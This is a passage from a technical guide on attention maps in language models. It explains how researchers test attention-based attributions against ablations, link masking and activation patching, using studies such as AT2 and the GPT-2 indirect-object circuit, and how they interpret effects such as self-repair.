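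One example illustrates the effect of the coefficients. When asked about a football report, Phi-3.5-mini answered that a kicker had made field goals of 27, 21 and 25 yards. Head 4 in layer 19 attended to those three numbers in the report, while two other heads attended to unrelated text. Averaging attention over all heads gave the highest score to a seemingly arbitrary token. AT2 and direct ablation with 256 runs both identified text related to the answer.

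The location of the useful heads varied between models. In Phi-3.5-mini the large coefficients clustered in the middle layers, but in the other two models they were spread across all the layers. Within a model, the coefficients carried over between tasks, and training on a generic set of instructions worked about as well as training on the task itself.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues also used the scores to improve answers on HotpotQA, a set of questions whose answers need two passages out of several, most of them distractors. They kept only the passages with the highest AT2 scores and generated the answer again. This improved the answers more than doing the same with averaged attention. The result is useful evidence because it does not depend on the two measures, which use the same kind of ablation that AT2 trains on.

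A large coefficient means that a head's attention correlates with influence on the output, not that the head causes it. A head whose removal would change nothing can still receive a large coefficient if it attends to the same tokens as a head that does affect the output. AT2 therefore gives much stronger support to the claim "document 3 influenced the answer" than to "document 3 influenced the answer through this head". A fixed coefficient also can't correct for differences between tokens within a head, such as one token having a very short value vector.

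Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge two further limits that come from using attention itself. The first is that the scores are additive, so they miss interactions. If two documents contain the same fact, removing either one may leave the answer unchanged while removing both eliminates it, and no sum of separate scores can reproduce that. The second is that the model uses attention to compute the whole distribution over next tokens. A model that gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4 will probably attend to the evidence for both, although only one appears in the answer.

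### Reasoning models that read images

Kang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model*, extended the approach to models that reason at length about a picture. They group the image into regions that roughly follow objects or blocks of text, hide random sets of regions from the model, and learn one coefficient per head from the results. The aim is to show which regions each reasoning step depends on while the model is still writing. They tested four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on mathematics, science, documents, code and general questions. These are the averages for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking:

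| Method | LDS | Top-5 drop | Seconds per 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| Averaged attention | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.020 |
| Relevance propagation (AttnLRP) | 0.71 | 0.89 | 2.60 |
| Token activation maps (TAM) | 0.69 | 0.99 | 1.90 |
| Learned attention | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.024 |

The other three models gave almost the same results, with an LDS of 0.40 or 0.41 for averaged attention and 0.70 for learned attention. A top-5 drop of 0.29 leaves the text at about 75% of its original probability, and a drop of 1.00 leaves it at about 37%. Removing five regions at random leaves it at about 90%.

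The random scores in the first row have a correlation of about 0.31 rather than the expected zero, probably because they are all positive. Their sum therefore grows with the number of visible regions, and the model's original answer tends to be more probable when more of the image is visible. Attention weights are also all positive, so the same effect raises the correlation for averaged attention. At 0.40, averaged attention is only slightly better than random scores, which makes it a poor predictor. Learned attention does much better, though its predictions account for only 65% of the variance in the measured effects of regions.

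Unlike AT2's coefficients, these coefficients lost accuracy when the task changed. Their LDS was 0.70 to 0.74 when they were trained and tested on the same kind of task, and 0.53 to 0.65 when they were tested on a different kind. Even the lowest of these scores was higher than averaged attention's score in any test. Training on a mixture of tasks prevented the loss of accuracy.

For debugging, a different weakness seems more serious. Kang and colleagues trained only on examples that the model answered correctly. The accuracy of the predictions stayed stable throughout chains of reasoning that ended in a correct answer, but began to fall about a fifth of the way through those that ended in a wrong one. They present this fall as an early warning of failure, and it may well be one. But it also means that the scores are least reliable for the answers a developer most wants to explain. An obvious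 next step is to test whether including failed examples in the training would help.

### Other comparisons from 2025 and 2026

In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026), a method that fits a model to ablations of each answer reached a high LDS on text: 0.83 and 0.89 on two question-answering datasets with LLaMA 3 8B, and 0.77 and 0.91 with Qwen 3 32B. The paper cautions that both the LDS and the top-k drop tend to favour methods that work by removing sources. The ranking of methods changed under a third measure, which controls what the model already knows. This matters for any prompt that repeats common knowledge, because a model can draw on a document and still answer correctly without it, in which case an ablation finds no influence.

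*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) compared methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by masking the tokens each one ranked highest in tests of factual recall, reading comprehension and sentiment. The attention-based methods were last-layer attention, averaged attention and attention rollout, which multiplies the attention maps of successive layers together. All three did worse than the paper's own method, which traces the answer token's score backwards through the layers. New methods usually do best in the papers that introduce them, but the weak performance of plain attention agrees with the other results.

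Attribution is harder in conversations with AI agents, because an answer may rest on the result of a tool call several turns earlier. *Tokengeist* (2026) compared AT2 with averaged attention on TauBench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations, using Phi-4-Mini and a DeepSeek reasoning model. AT2 did better with both models, but weighting heads differently cannot make up for failing to trace indirect routes. Tracing in stages, from the answer to the turn it drew on and then to earlier turns, produced a bigger gain, raising the share of sources found from around 20% to between 80% and 90%.

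The remaining cases are small but instructive, since in each of them the brightest part of the map was the wrong place to look:

- *Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) inserted five kinds of message into runs in which a language model's behaviour had broken down. The message that drew the most attention had no effect on what the model did next. The only one with an effect ranked third of the five. The attention figures are averages over the heads of one layer, in 36 matched cases.
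- *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) studied a transformer trained on a problem about elliptic curves, whose inputs are numbers indexed 1, 2, 3 and so on. The positions with the most attention were 11 and 13. The test was activation patching, which replaces an internal value from one run with the value from another run. By that test position 31 mattered most, although it received almost no attention, and position 11 was not among the top ten. The map did correctly suggest that prime-numbered positions mattered in general.

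Looking at a single head can help if it is chosen by a sound method. *RCStat* (2025) ranked the heads of one layer with a statistical score and compared their maps for a question with a numerical answer. The top head attended precisely to the tokens of the correct number, while the bottom head spread its attention over irrelevant tokens. A sharp focus on the correct number makes a map look plausible as an explanation, but a developer who picks a head because its map looks right has selected only for plausibility.

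### Raising the attention to function words

The comparisons so far test whether attention weights predict the effect of removing something. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) changed the weights themselves. They studied function words, by which they mean articles, prepositions and punctuation, because they suspected that these relay context along a sentence.

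In one model, OPT-1.3B, prepositions did seem to matter. Replacing all of them in the 60 tokens before a target word lowered the word's probability by 0.095, against 0.068 for replacing the same number of content words. GPT-2 and LLaMA-3.2-1B showed no such pattern. Dangal and Shakya then added a bias to the attention scores:

softmax(QKᵀ/√d + B)

B equals δ in the columns of function words and zero elsewhere, in every head of every layer. At the strongest setting, δ = 2, the average attention on function words five tokens back rose by 16% in OPT-1.3B (from 0.0113 to 0.0131) and by 24% in LLaMA-3.2-1B (from 0.0112 to 0.0139). If the simplest form of the relay idea were right, the models should have made better use of context.

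| Model | Seeds | Effect of the bias |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 10 | None significant |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 2 | None significant |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 2 | Harmful, by up to 5.03 points |
| OPT-1.3B | 5 | From +2.82 to −1.53 points, about zero overall |

Each seed is one random draw of texts, so each LLaMA row rests on two draws. The reported 5-point harm in LLaMA-3.2-3B came at δ = 0.1, the weakest bias tested, which raises a function word's weight by at most 11%. Dangal and Shakya call this result preliminary, and it may be noise. In OPT-1.3B, the bias helped at distances of 10 to 30 tokens and did slight harm at 40 to 90.

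Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention describes the computation without driving it, but their experiment supports a narrower claim. All four models have fewer than 3.5 billion parameters, and none was trained to follow instructions. Dangal and Shakya checked the rise in attention only at a distance of five tokens, while many of the null results concern distances of 40 and more, where the bias may have affected attention differently. The rise is also oddly small. A bias of 2 multiplies a function word's weight by e², or about 7.4, relative to every other token in its row. For the final increase to be only 16–24%, function words must already have held about 80% of the attention in the rows that dominate the average, or the scores in later layers must have shifted to offset the bias.

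It is also not entirely clear what the points in the table measure. The paper treats them as changes in behaviour but expresses them as "degradation", and its methods section defines only one percentage under that name, the decline of attention with distance. If the table reports that decline, the experiment tells us little about the models' predictions.

A further experiment, on retrieving one name among four similar facts, was meant to show that the decline of attention with distance does not predict performance. However, the decline matched the difference in performance between the two larger models tested. Attention falls off more steeply in LLaMA-3.2-1B than in OPT-1.3B, and at 80 tokens LLaMA ranked the right name first in 58.5% of trials, compared with 84% for OPT. The comparison within each model fits the paper's conclusion better. As the distance grew from 10 to 80 tokens, OPT's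 success rate rose from 36% to 84%, although its average attention falls by more than half over that range. But the longer gap also moved the facts further apart, which could have made them easier to tell apart.

Even if these null results are right, they would not contradict AT2. Removing a token takes away everything it contributes, whereas raising its weight gives the model more of a vector it already has and less of the other tokens' vectors. An answer can therefore depend on a document without improving when the document's weight is doubled. This means developers can't count on repairing an answer by boosting attention to the document that an attribution method marks as influential.

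### When weights are a usable predictor

Attention weights are useful predictors of influence on the output when someone has chosen the heads by checking them against ablations on the same model and similar tasks. Averages over all heads are less reliable. They predict influence well enough on some models, but a developer can find out which ones only by running ablations, and could then use those ablations to learn a coefficient for each head instead. Attention weights that haven't been checked this way can still suggest what to test first.

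Calibration is most useful when many answers need attribution, as in a product that attributes every answer it gives. For a single answer with ten documents in the prompt, removing each document in turn takes ten extra runs and measures the effect directly. AT2's training takes 64,000 runs. If direct ablation takes 32 runs per answer, training uses fewer runs overall after about 2,000 answers. Kang and colleagues reached more than 90% of their best LDS with 1,000 training examples, so the threshold may be nearer 1,000 answers.

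Anyone who calibrates should hold back some ablations and use them to compute the LDS for the learned scores, averaged attention, and random positive numbers as a baseline. Computing it separately for correct and incorrect answers is also useful. If the learned scores do little better than the random ones on incorrect answers, they can't be used for debugging, even if their overall LDS is high.

The evidence for learned attention comes from models of up to 9 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading ones. The method also needs the attention weights, which commercial services generally don't provide. A developer can use any model to test a document's influence by removing it from the prompt and asking again. Without access to the output probabilities, though, the developer has to compare the text of the answers, over several runs if the model samples at random.

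## Turning a reading into a hypothesis and testing it

Removing a document from the prompt shows whether it influenced the answer, but not through which attention head. So a developer's reading of an attention map has to be precise enough to make clear which intervention would test it. Kadem and Zheng describe visualisation as a source of hypotheses and intervention as the way to check them. This approach works for interpreting a single bright cell as well as for a research project.

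### Writing the reading as a claim

A testable claim names a cause, an outcome and the direction in which the outcome should move. One template covers most cases:

> In [these prompts], [this change to the cause] will [raise or lower] [this outcome] by more than [this control change] does.

In the code-review example, a retrieved review recommended a null check. The claim "the model relied on the retrieved review" is hard to contradict, but a more specific prediction is easier: "In this prompt, replacing the recommendation with an unrelated one of the same length will lower the log-probability of 'null check' by more than replacing another sentence of the review will."

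The developer should then name a rival explanation that predicts a different result. Here the rival is that the code alone prompted the null check. If so, replacing the recommendation should change little, while repairing the code but keeping the recommendation should make "null check" much less probable. If both edits lower the probability, the model used both sources. For a claim about one attention link, the usual rival is that the same information reaches the output by another route.

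The prediction has to come before the experiment. Khan, P and Shaik (2026), in *Deneb-Vritra*, wrote down numerical predictions for a series of experiments on Laya, a small model that chooses one of several options, each with a name and a description. Nine of the twelve predictions they could score failed. For example, they expected the model to pick up the option names in the first third of its 28 layers, but it did so in layers 14 to 17. Without this prediction, they could have explained the middle layers afterwards just as easily as the early ones.

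### Choosing an outcome measure

The three common outcome measures are the log-probability of the answer, the difference between two logits, and accuracy over many prompts. A logit is the score a model gives a possible next token before the final softmax.

Log-probability suits long answers. *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (2026) feeds the model the target answer token by token and averages the log-probabilities, so that the runs with and without an intervention are scored on the same text. It reports the relative change:

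Δ% = (ℓₘ − ℓ₀) / |ℓ₀| × 100

where ℓ₀ is the average before the intervention and ℓₘ the average after it. A fall from −0.50 to −0.75 is a change of −50%, and a negative value means that the blocked part of the prompt had supported the answer. A positive value means that it had competed with the answer. The same fall of 0.25 from a starting point of −2.00 would be only −12.5%, so percentages from different models or tasks are not comparable.

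The logit difference suits a choice between two answers, such as "positive" and "negative", and doesn't change when both logits rise equally. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer it for exploratory work because the parts of a transformer add to logits, while the effect of the same addition on a probability depends on the starting point. Suppose only these two words are possible and an intervention raises the toy review's score by 0.87. If the score starts at 0, the probability of "positive" rises from 50% to 70%. If it starts at +2.47, the probability rises from 92% to 97%. Accuracy would not change in the second case, because the answer is "positive" both before and after.

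Accuracy is still the right measure for a claim about whether the model gets the task right. The logit difference can rise just because the wrong answer's logit fell, so Heimersheim and Nanda advise looking at each logit separately. They also compute several measures for every experiment, which adds almost no work once the model has run.

### Four interventions

| Intervention | Question it answers | Access it needs |
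|---|---|---|
| Edit or remove input tokens | Does this text influence the output by any route? | Ability to send prompts |
| Mask one attention link | Does influence pass directly from this position to that one in this head? | Model weights and attention code that the developer can change |
| Ablate a head | Does the output depend on what this head contributes? | Model weights and a way to overwrite a head's output |
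| Patch activations between paired prompts | Does this component carry what differs between the prompts? | The same, plus a well-matched pair of prompts |

*Editing the input* means recording the outcome for the original prompt, changing one piece of text, and recording the outcome again. Replacing a passage with a neutral one of the same length is usually better than deleting it, because deletion also shifts the position of everything after it. The difference between the two outcomes combines the effects of every route from the text to the output, so the developer cannot use it to separate one route from another.

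*Masking a link* uses the mechanism that already hides later tokens from earlier ones. The attention formula has a mask term M:

softmax(QKᵀ/√d + M)V

The mask M is minus infinity wherever the model must not attend and zero elsewhere. To cut the link from position i to position j, the developer sets Mᵢⱼ to minus infinity in the chosen head and runs the rest of the model as usual. The softmax then gives token j a weight of exactly zero and spreads the weight it would have had over the other tokens.

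In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) called this attention knockout and applied it to prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", which the model should complete with "Apple". They blocked the last position from attending to the subject ("Beats Music") in every head across a window of neighbouring layers. In the middle and upper layers, this cut the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other words cut it by 35% to 45%, with the largest effect in earlier layers. The model therefore moves information about the relation to the last position first and information about the subject later. Because the experiment blocked all heads at once, it doesn't support a claim about any single head.

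*Ablating a head* means overwriting its whole output. Zero ablation replaces the output with zeros, mean ablation with its average over a reference set of prompts, and resample ablation with its output on another prompt. The toy head lowers the score by 0.53, so zero ablation raises the score by 0.53. If the head lowers the score by 0.40 on average over a set of reviews, mean ablation raises the score by only 0.13. Resample ablation gives a different result for each prompt, so the developer has to average over many draws.

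These numbers differ because each ablation compares the head with a different baseline. Zero ablation sets the head's output to zero, which later layers may never have encountered in training. Mean ablation keeps whatever is constant across the reference set and removes what varies, so the choice of reference set is part of the hypothesis.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all three on one scale. For a component whose value is a on the original prompt and a′ on a partner prompt, replacing the value with v amounts to a dose of

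λ = 1 − 2(v − a)/(a′ − a)

A dose of 1 leaves the component unchanged, −1 gives it the value from the partner prompt, and 0 puts it halfway between the two. Suppose the partner of "not good" is "very good", where the toy head adds +0.47. Zero ablation of the head on "not good" is then a dose of about −0.06, close to the halfway point. If the partner is instead "not bad", where the head adds −0.33, the same ablation is a dose of −4.3, far outside the range between the two prompts' values. A developer who ablates with zeros or averages does not choose the dose, and it changes from prompt to prompt.

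*Activation patching* lets the developer choose the replacement deliberately. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs:

1. Run the clean prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and store the internal values.
2. Run a corrupted prompt, such as "The Colosseum is in", and record the output.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but insert one stored value from the clean run.

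If the logit of "Paris" minus that of "Rome" is +4 in the first run, −4 in the second and −2 in the third, the patch has restored 2 of the 8 points, or a quarter of the difference. Heimersheim and Nanda call this direction denoising, and it shows whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising inserts a value from the corrupted run into the clean one to see whether it breaks the answer, which shows whether the component is necessary to maintain the behaviour.

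Noising and denoising can give different results. If the output needs both of two components, restoring only one has no effect, but breaking either one damages the output. If either component is enough, restoring one recovers the output and breaking one has no effect. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library, recommends noising to find components that must stay intact and denoising to find those that can change the result alone. It reserves zero ablation for cases where no paired prompt exists.

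The pair of prompts determines what the experiment can find. Patching between "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in" locates the parts of the model that handle the landmark, while patching between the English prompt and its Italian translation locates the parts that handle the language. Neither pair would reveal a head that does the same thing in both prompts. Zhang and Nanda recommend replacing words with similar ones rather than adding random noise to the clean prompt, because noise can push the model into states it never reaches with ordinary text.

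### Two ways to cut the same link

Masking removes a token before the softmax. A developer can also leave the weights unchanged and subtract the token's contribution afterwards. In the toy example, the start token, "not" and "good" had weights of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 and projected values of +0.1, −4.0 and +2.0, which gave the head a score of −0.53.

Masking "not" leaves weights of 0.70 and 0.10, which the softmax scales up to 0.875 and 0.125 so that they sum to 1. The head's score becomes 0.875 × 0.1 + 0.125 × 2.0, or +0.34. Deleting the contribution of "not" without rescaling gives 0.07 + 0.20, or +0.27.

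| Token cut | Score after deleting its contribution | Score after masking it |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.53 | −0.53 |
| Start token | −0.60 | −2.00 |
| "not" | +0.27 | +0.34 |
| "good" | −0.73 | −0.81 |

The two operations have nearly the same effect for "not" but very different effects for the start token. Deleting the start token's contribution changes the score by −0.07, because that is all it added. Masking the token changes the score by −1.47, more than masking "not" does. The start token had 70% of the weight, so masking it raises the weight on "not" from 0.20 to 0.67.

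If s is the head's score, a the token's weight and v its projected value, deletion changes the score by −av. Masking changes it by

a(s − v)/(1 − a)

The effect of masking a token therefore depends on how far its value is from the head's current score, and a large weight magnifies the difference. Masking a token whose value is exactly zero can have a large effect, while deleting it has none.

Deletion measures how much the information from a token added to the head's output in a given run, while masking shows what the head would have contributed if it could not attend to that token. A developer who sees a bright start token and wants to know whether it pushed the verdict towards negative needs deletion. Masking makes the head attend elsewhere, and a large effect from that change would be easy to mistake for the effect of information in the start token.

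Deleting the start token's contribution leaves weights that sum to 0.30, which a softmax never produces. Masking keeps the sum at 1 but can give tokens far more weight than the model would. A third option is to keep the weights and replace the value vector for "not" with one from a paired prompt. If that prompt had "very" in place of "not", with a projected value of +1.0, the score would become 0.07 + 0.20 + 0.20, or +0.47. This compares the effects of the two value vectors with the attention pattern held fixed.

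### Controls and repeated prompts

Any large enough disturbance will change a model's output, so the developer needs to check whether this one has more effect than similar disturbances. Experiments by Khan and colleagues show how to check this for a claim about attention links. Laya computes its score for each option at a marker token placed before the option's name and description. Khan and colleagues moved each name to a different option's description and counted how often the model chose the option that now had the correct name. Their main fine-tuned version chose that option on 66.9% of 320 questions.

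Blocking the links from the markers to the names in layers 14 to 17 reduced this to 16.2%. As a control, they blocked the links from the same markers to the question, the text under discussion and the other options. None of these moved the rate by more than 5.9 points in any window of four layers. They also blocked the name links with the names in their proper places, which should not affect accuracy, and it stayed at 90.0%, compared with 90.3% before. Without that check, the drop to 16.2% could have meant that the model had stopped working.

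The head-ablation experiments show why the second check matters. Ablating the 80 heads with the largest effects on the name shortcut lowered it from 75.0% to 29.4% on the questions set aside for testing. But accuracy with the original names also fell, from 90.3% to 41.9%, so those heads did much more than pick up names. Ablating only the top ten lowered the shortcut to 66.9%, compared with 73.6% for ten random heads.

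Attention weights would have helped Khan and colleagues choose the layers but not the heads. Across windows of layers, attention from markers to names correlated at 0.73 with the effect of blocking those links, although there were only 13 windows and they overlapped. Across 448 heads, a head's attention to the names correlated at 0.01 with the effect of ablating that head.

How to repeat a test depends on the claim. For a claim about one answer, the developer can keep the prompt and vary details that should not matter, such as the order of the documents or the wording of the replacement text. A claim about a head's role in a task needs testing on many prompts, including some that were not used to choose the head. Khan and colleagues chose components using questions about departments and topics, then tested them on questions about hardware failures and sentiment. It helps to report how often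 the outcome moved in the predicted direction as well as the average change, since a few extreme prompts can account for the average change.

Exhaustive testing takes many runs, which is one reason to test only a few candidates. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) note in *Matryoshka Attribution* that testing every component individually takes one run per component. Testing all combinations of n components takes 2ⁿ runs. Ablating each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads on 200 prompts takes 28,800 runs, and ablating every pair takes about two million. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest starting with whole layers and then narrowing down. Heads with large AT2 coefficients are also reasonable candidates.

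The developer should also test the tool before trusting any result. Khan and colleagues replaced the model's attention code with a version they could modify, then confirmed that its logits matched the original's to within 0.00006 when they changed nothing. Patching a layer with its own values should also have no effect, and in their test the difference was exactly zero.

### A case from 2022: choosing between two names

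The best-known study of this kind, *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), examined GPT-2 small, which is tiny by current standards. But it used attention maps and interventions together at every step, and other researchers have since retested its conclusions more thoroughly than almost any others about a language model.

In the indirect object identification task, the model should continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Wang and colleagues generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and measured the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the other name. The difference averaged 3.56, and the correct name had the higher logit in 99.3% of sentences. The model looks less capable on other measures. The correct name had an average probability of only 49%, and *Reading Task Failure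 Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of about 80%, presumably because it counts any other next word as an error.

They first looked for heads that affect the output directly. Ordinary patching can't isolate these, because changing one head also changes what later heads compute. They therefore developed path patching. For each sentence, they also ran a version with three unrelated names. They inserted one head's output from that version into the original run, held all other heads at their original values, and recorded the change in the logit difference.

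Patching any of three heads caused a large drop. All three attended strongly to "Mary" from the last position, with an average weight of 0.59, which suggested that they copy the name they attend to. To test this, Wang and colleagues passed many names through each head's value and output matrices. The name passed in was among the five highest-scoring tokens in more than 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The researchers called these three heads name movers.

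Patching either of two other heads *raised* the logit difference. These heads also attended to the right name but made it less likely. Wang and colleagues called them negative name movers and speculated that they keep the model from being overconfident when it is wrong. On an attention map, all five heads show a bright cell between the last position and "Mary". A developer who took that cell as the reason for the answer would get the direction of the effect wrong for two of them.

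Wang and colleagues next asked why the name movers attend to "Mary" and not "John". Four earlier heads attended to the second "John", with an average weight of 0.51. When they patched these four heads, the name movers shifted attention from "Mary" to the first "John". The attention weight was itself the outcome here, so comparing the maps before and after the intervention does show what causes the attention pattern.

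Then they ablated all three name movers together, replacing their outputs with averages over sentences with three unrelated names. The task's sentences always repeat one name, so averages over those would have preserved a clue. The logit difference fell by only 5%, when it should have collapsed. When they repeated the path patching in the ablated model, they found other heads doing much of what the name movers had done. They selected eight of these and called them backup name movers. Before the ablation, four had behaved much like name movers, while others had attended to both names or mostly to "John". Wang and colleagues suspected that the cause was dropout, a training method that switches off parts of a network at random.

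The full account covers 26 heads in seven groups. When Wang and colleagues replaced all other heads with averages, these 26 still produced 87% of the original logit difference. But a search for weak points found sets of heads whose removal had different effects on the 26-head version and the full model. The gap between the effects reached 87% of the original logit difference. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the account is incomplete.

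### Re-examinations of the 2022 study

The search method affects which heads are found. Zhang and Nanda patched one head at a time on the same task, without path patching. Using paired names and the logit difference, they detected only one of the three name movers. With random noise and probability as the outcome, they detected none of them. All the heads they found were in the original account, so the simpler method mainly erred by missing heads.

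Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested the explanation with sentences in which both names appear twice. They inserted "Mary was happy" between the opening clause about the trip to the store and the clause in which John gives someone a drink. According to the 2022 account, the model discards whichever name is repeated, so repeating both should leave it without an answer. GPT-2 small still gave "Mary" a higher logit than "John", by 2.12, and the 26 heads on their own gave a larger difference of 2.72. With a third "Mary", the difference was 1.23 for the full model and 3.17 for the 26 heads.

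This happened because the ablation, which replaced everything outside the account with averages, cut off the information that "Mary" was repeated but not the information that "John" was. The isolated heads therefore always suppressed "John", which happened to be right. When Nainani and colleagues searched for the heads that the full model uses on the new sentences, they found the same ones with some additional connections, so the list of heads held up better than the explanation of what they compute.

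*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) also varied the wording, using an automated method that keeps 5% of the connections in GPT-2. On a scale where 1 matches the full model, a set of connections found on ordinary two-person sentences scored 0.07 on those sentences, −0.41 on sentences with filler text, and −0.62 on sentences with a third person. Since 0.07 is already very poor, these results are better evidence about the method at that size than about whether explanations transfer. They are still a good reason to try more than one template.

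Ahmad and colleagues offer a different account of the backup heads. They fit each head's contribution to the answer with a line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

where λ is the dose applied to the name movers and γ is a fixed coefficient. Take a head with own = 0.7 and γ = −0.5. In an ordinary run (λ = 1) it contributes 0.2, and when the ablation removes the name movers' signal (λ = 0) it contributes 0.7. It appears to switch on, although nothing about it has changed. Of the ten heads that their intervention could reach in GPT-2 small, seven followed such a line, and γ was negative in all seven. The backup therefore seems to be a response that was already present before the ablation. It still hides most of the name movers' effect from anyone who only ablates them.

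The account is also specific to one trained model. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-2 small with five models of the same architecture that differed from one another only in their training seed. All six models chose the right name in 98.9% to 99.8% of cases. The researchers patched sets of heads between paired prompts to find the smallest set that carried the answer in each model. GPT-2 small needed three heads and the other five models needed two each, though some of the five also needed three when the required success rate was higher.

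### When only an API is available

Through an API that returns only text, or text with log-probabilities, a developer can edit the input but cannot mask links, ablate heads or patch activations. Text edits can still make a well-controlled experiment, and Wang and colleagues ran one using only the model's outputs. They added a sentence in the middle of the prompt that repeated the right name, as in "Mary had a good day", and the model then preferred the wrong name in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. The extra sentence alone could have caused confusion, so they also tested sentences of the same form that repeated "John". With those, the model preferred the wrong name in only 0.4% of cases, so the increase came from which name was repeated and not from the added length.

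Without log-probabilities, the developer has to sample each version of the prompt several times and count how often the answer mentions a null check. Suppose it does in 7 of 10 runs with the recommendation and 3 of 10 without it. The difference is 40 percentage points, but its standard error is about 20, so a good part of it could easily be due to chance. With 70 of 100 against 30 of 100, the standard error is about 6.5 points and the effect is clear. Alternating between the two versions guards against a change in the service partway through the test.

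More sampling does not help with claims about a model's internals. He and colleagues built two small networks with different internal wiring but identical output probabilities for every input at a chosen delay, so no number of input-output trials at that delay can tell them apart. Recording one internal unit gave odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right network after about 17 trials.

Running the prompt through an open-weight model and inspecting its attention heads can suggest which edits to try, but it cannot show how the commercial model produced its answer. Even models that differ only in their random seed can rely on different numbers of heads for the same task.

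## Interpreting the result of an intervention

An intervention yields a difference between two runs, which the developer still has to interpret. An attention head can be relevant even if the answer survives its ablation, and the answer can collapse even if the head wasn't responsible for it.

### When the output barely changes

Ablating one component may have little effect because another can do the same job. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (Kousar and Zia, 2026) measured how much damage one-at-a-time ablations can miss in a family of image classifiers that combine attention with another type of layer, called Mamba. Removing all the blocks of one type together did 3.7 to 8.4 times as much damage as the total from removing each block separately. If several heads attend to the same document, the developer should therefore also ablate them as a group.

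The outcome measure may also be at its ceiling. Even log-probability barely changes when the model is nearly certain. If only two answers are possible and one has a probability of 99.9%, lowering its logit by 2 still leaves it at 99.3%, while the logit difference falls by the full 2 points.

Sometimes the manipulation did not change the attention or the input as intended. This may have happened when Dangal and Shakya applied a strong bias towards function words, which raised the average attention on them by at most 24%. After masking a link, the developer should print the attention weight to confirm that it is zero. After editing a long prompt, they should confirm that the edited passage reached the model.

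### Self-repair after ablation

Later parts of a model can also compensate for an ablation, which researchers call self-repair. The backup heads in GPT-2 small were the first known case, and Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout had caused them. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues then found in *The Hydra Effect* (2023) that ablating one attention layer made another compensate even in models trained without dropout.

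Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single heads in several model families on ordinary text. A head's direct effect (DE) is the amount it adds to the logit of the correct next token. If nothing else reacted, ablating the head would lower the logit by that amount, so they define

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

If a head adds 0.5 to a logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Many of the later heads in the models tested showed some self-repair. It was usually incomplete, and it varied so much between tokens that some heads' direct effects barely predicted the drop in the logit. On some tokens the repair exceeded the original effect, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction.

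Part of the repair involves no later head or feed-forward layer at all. Before computing logits, the model divides the residual stream by a scale S that is proportional to the stream's length. Ablating a head usually shortens the stream, and dividing by the smaller scale S′ enlarges everything that remains:

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE

Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, the head added 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling offsets roughly 30% of a head's direct effect on average. Using the difference between two logits as the outcome should partly remedy this. If that difference is 3, the first term adds only 0.06.

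The remaining repair comes from components that react to the missing head. Some feed-forward neurons normally cancel part of what a head writes, so they have less to cancel once it is gone. *Copy Suppression* (2023) found a similar effect in GPT-2 small. After the name movers were ablated, 39% of the repair came from the two heads that normally make the right name less likely.

Self-repair makes "the effect of this head" ambiguous. The head's contribution is what it added in the original run, while ablation measures how the output changes when the head is removed. It is better to report both numbers than only one. Partial repair is less of a problem when the aim is only to find the important heads, because a few heads matter far more than the rest and usually still stand out.

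### Zero, mean or resampled replacement

The choice of replacement affects how much the ablation disturbs the rest of the model. Rushing and Nanda tested this for one head in Pythia-160M, using the tokens on which the head had the largest direct effect. Zero ablation caused the final rescaling to amplify the remaining logits on all of these tokens, while mean ablation did so on 98.75% and resample ablation on 90.66%. For another head, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct logit even though the head had been helping to increase it.

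*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, used zero ablation because mean ablation often failed to distinguish between groups of heads. It takes a large drop in performance as evidence only that the model needs the heads under complete removal. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) prefers mean and resample ablation because they leave general grammatical processing intact, which makes it easier to isolate one task.

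Zero ablation can also make irrelevant components look necessary. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) tried to reduce models to the parts needed for one task, and had to keep more components with zero ablation than with mean ablation. This is probably because zeroing an irrelevant component can disrupt later components that matter.

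A value from a matched prompt is usually the best replacement when the question is about one answer. Mean ablation, which substitutes the average value, is a reasonable second choice, but the model may not normally produce that average. For example, a head that outputs +1 and −1 equally often, and nothing else, has an average of 0, which it never outputs.

### When the output changes a lot

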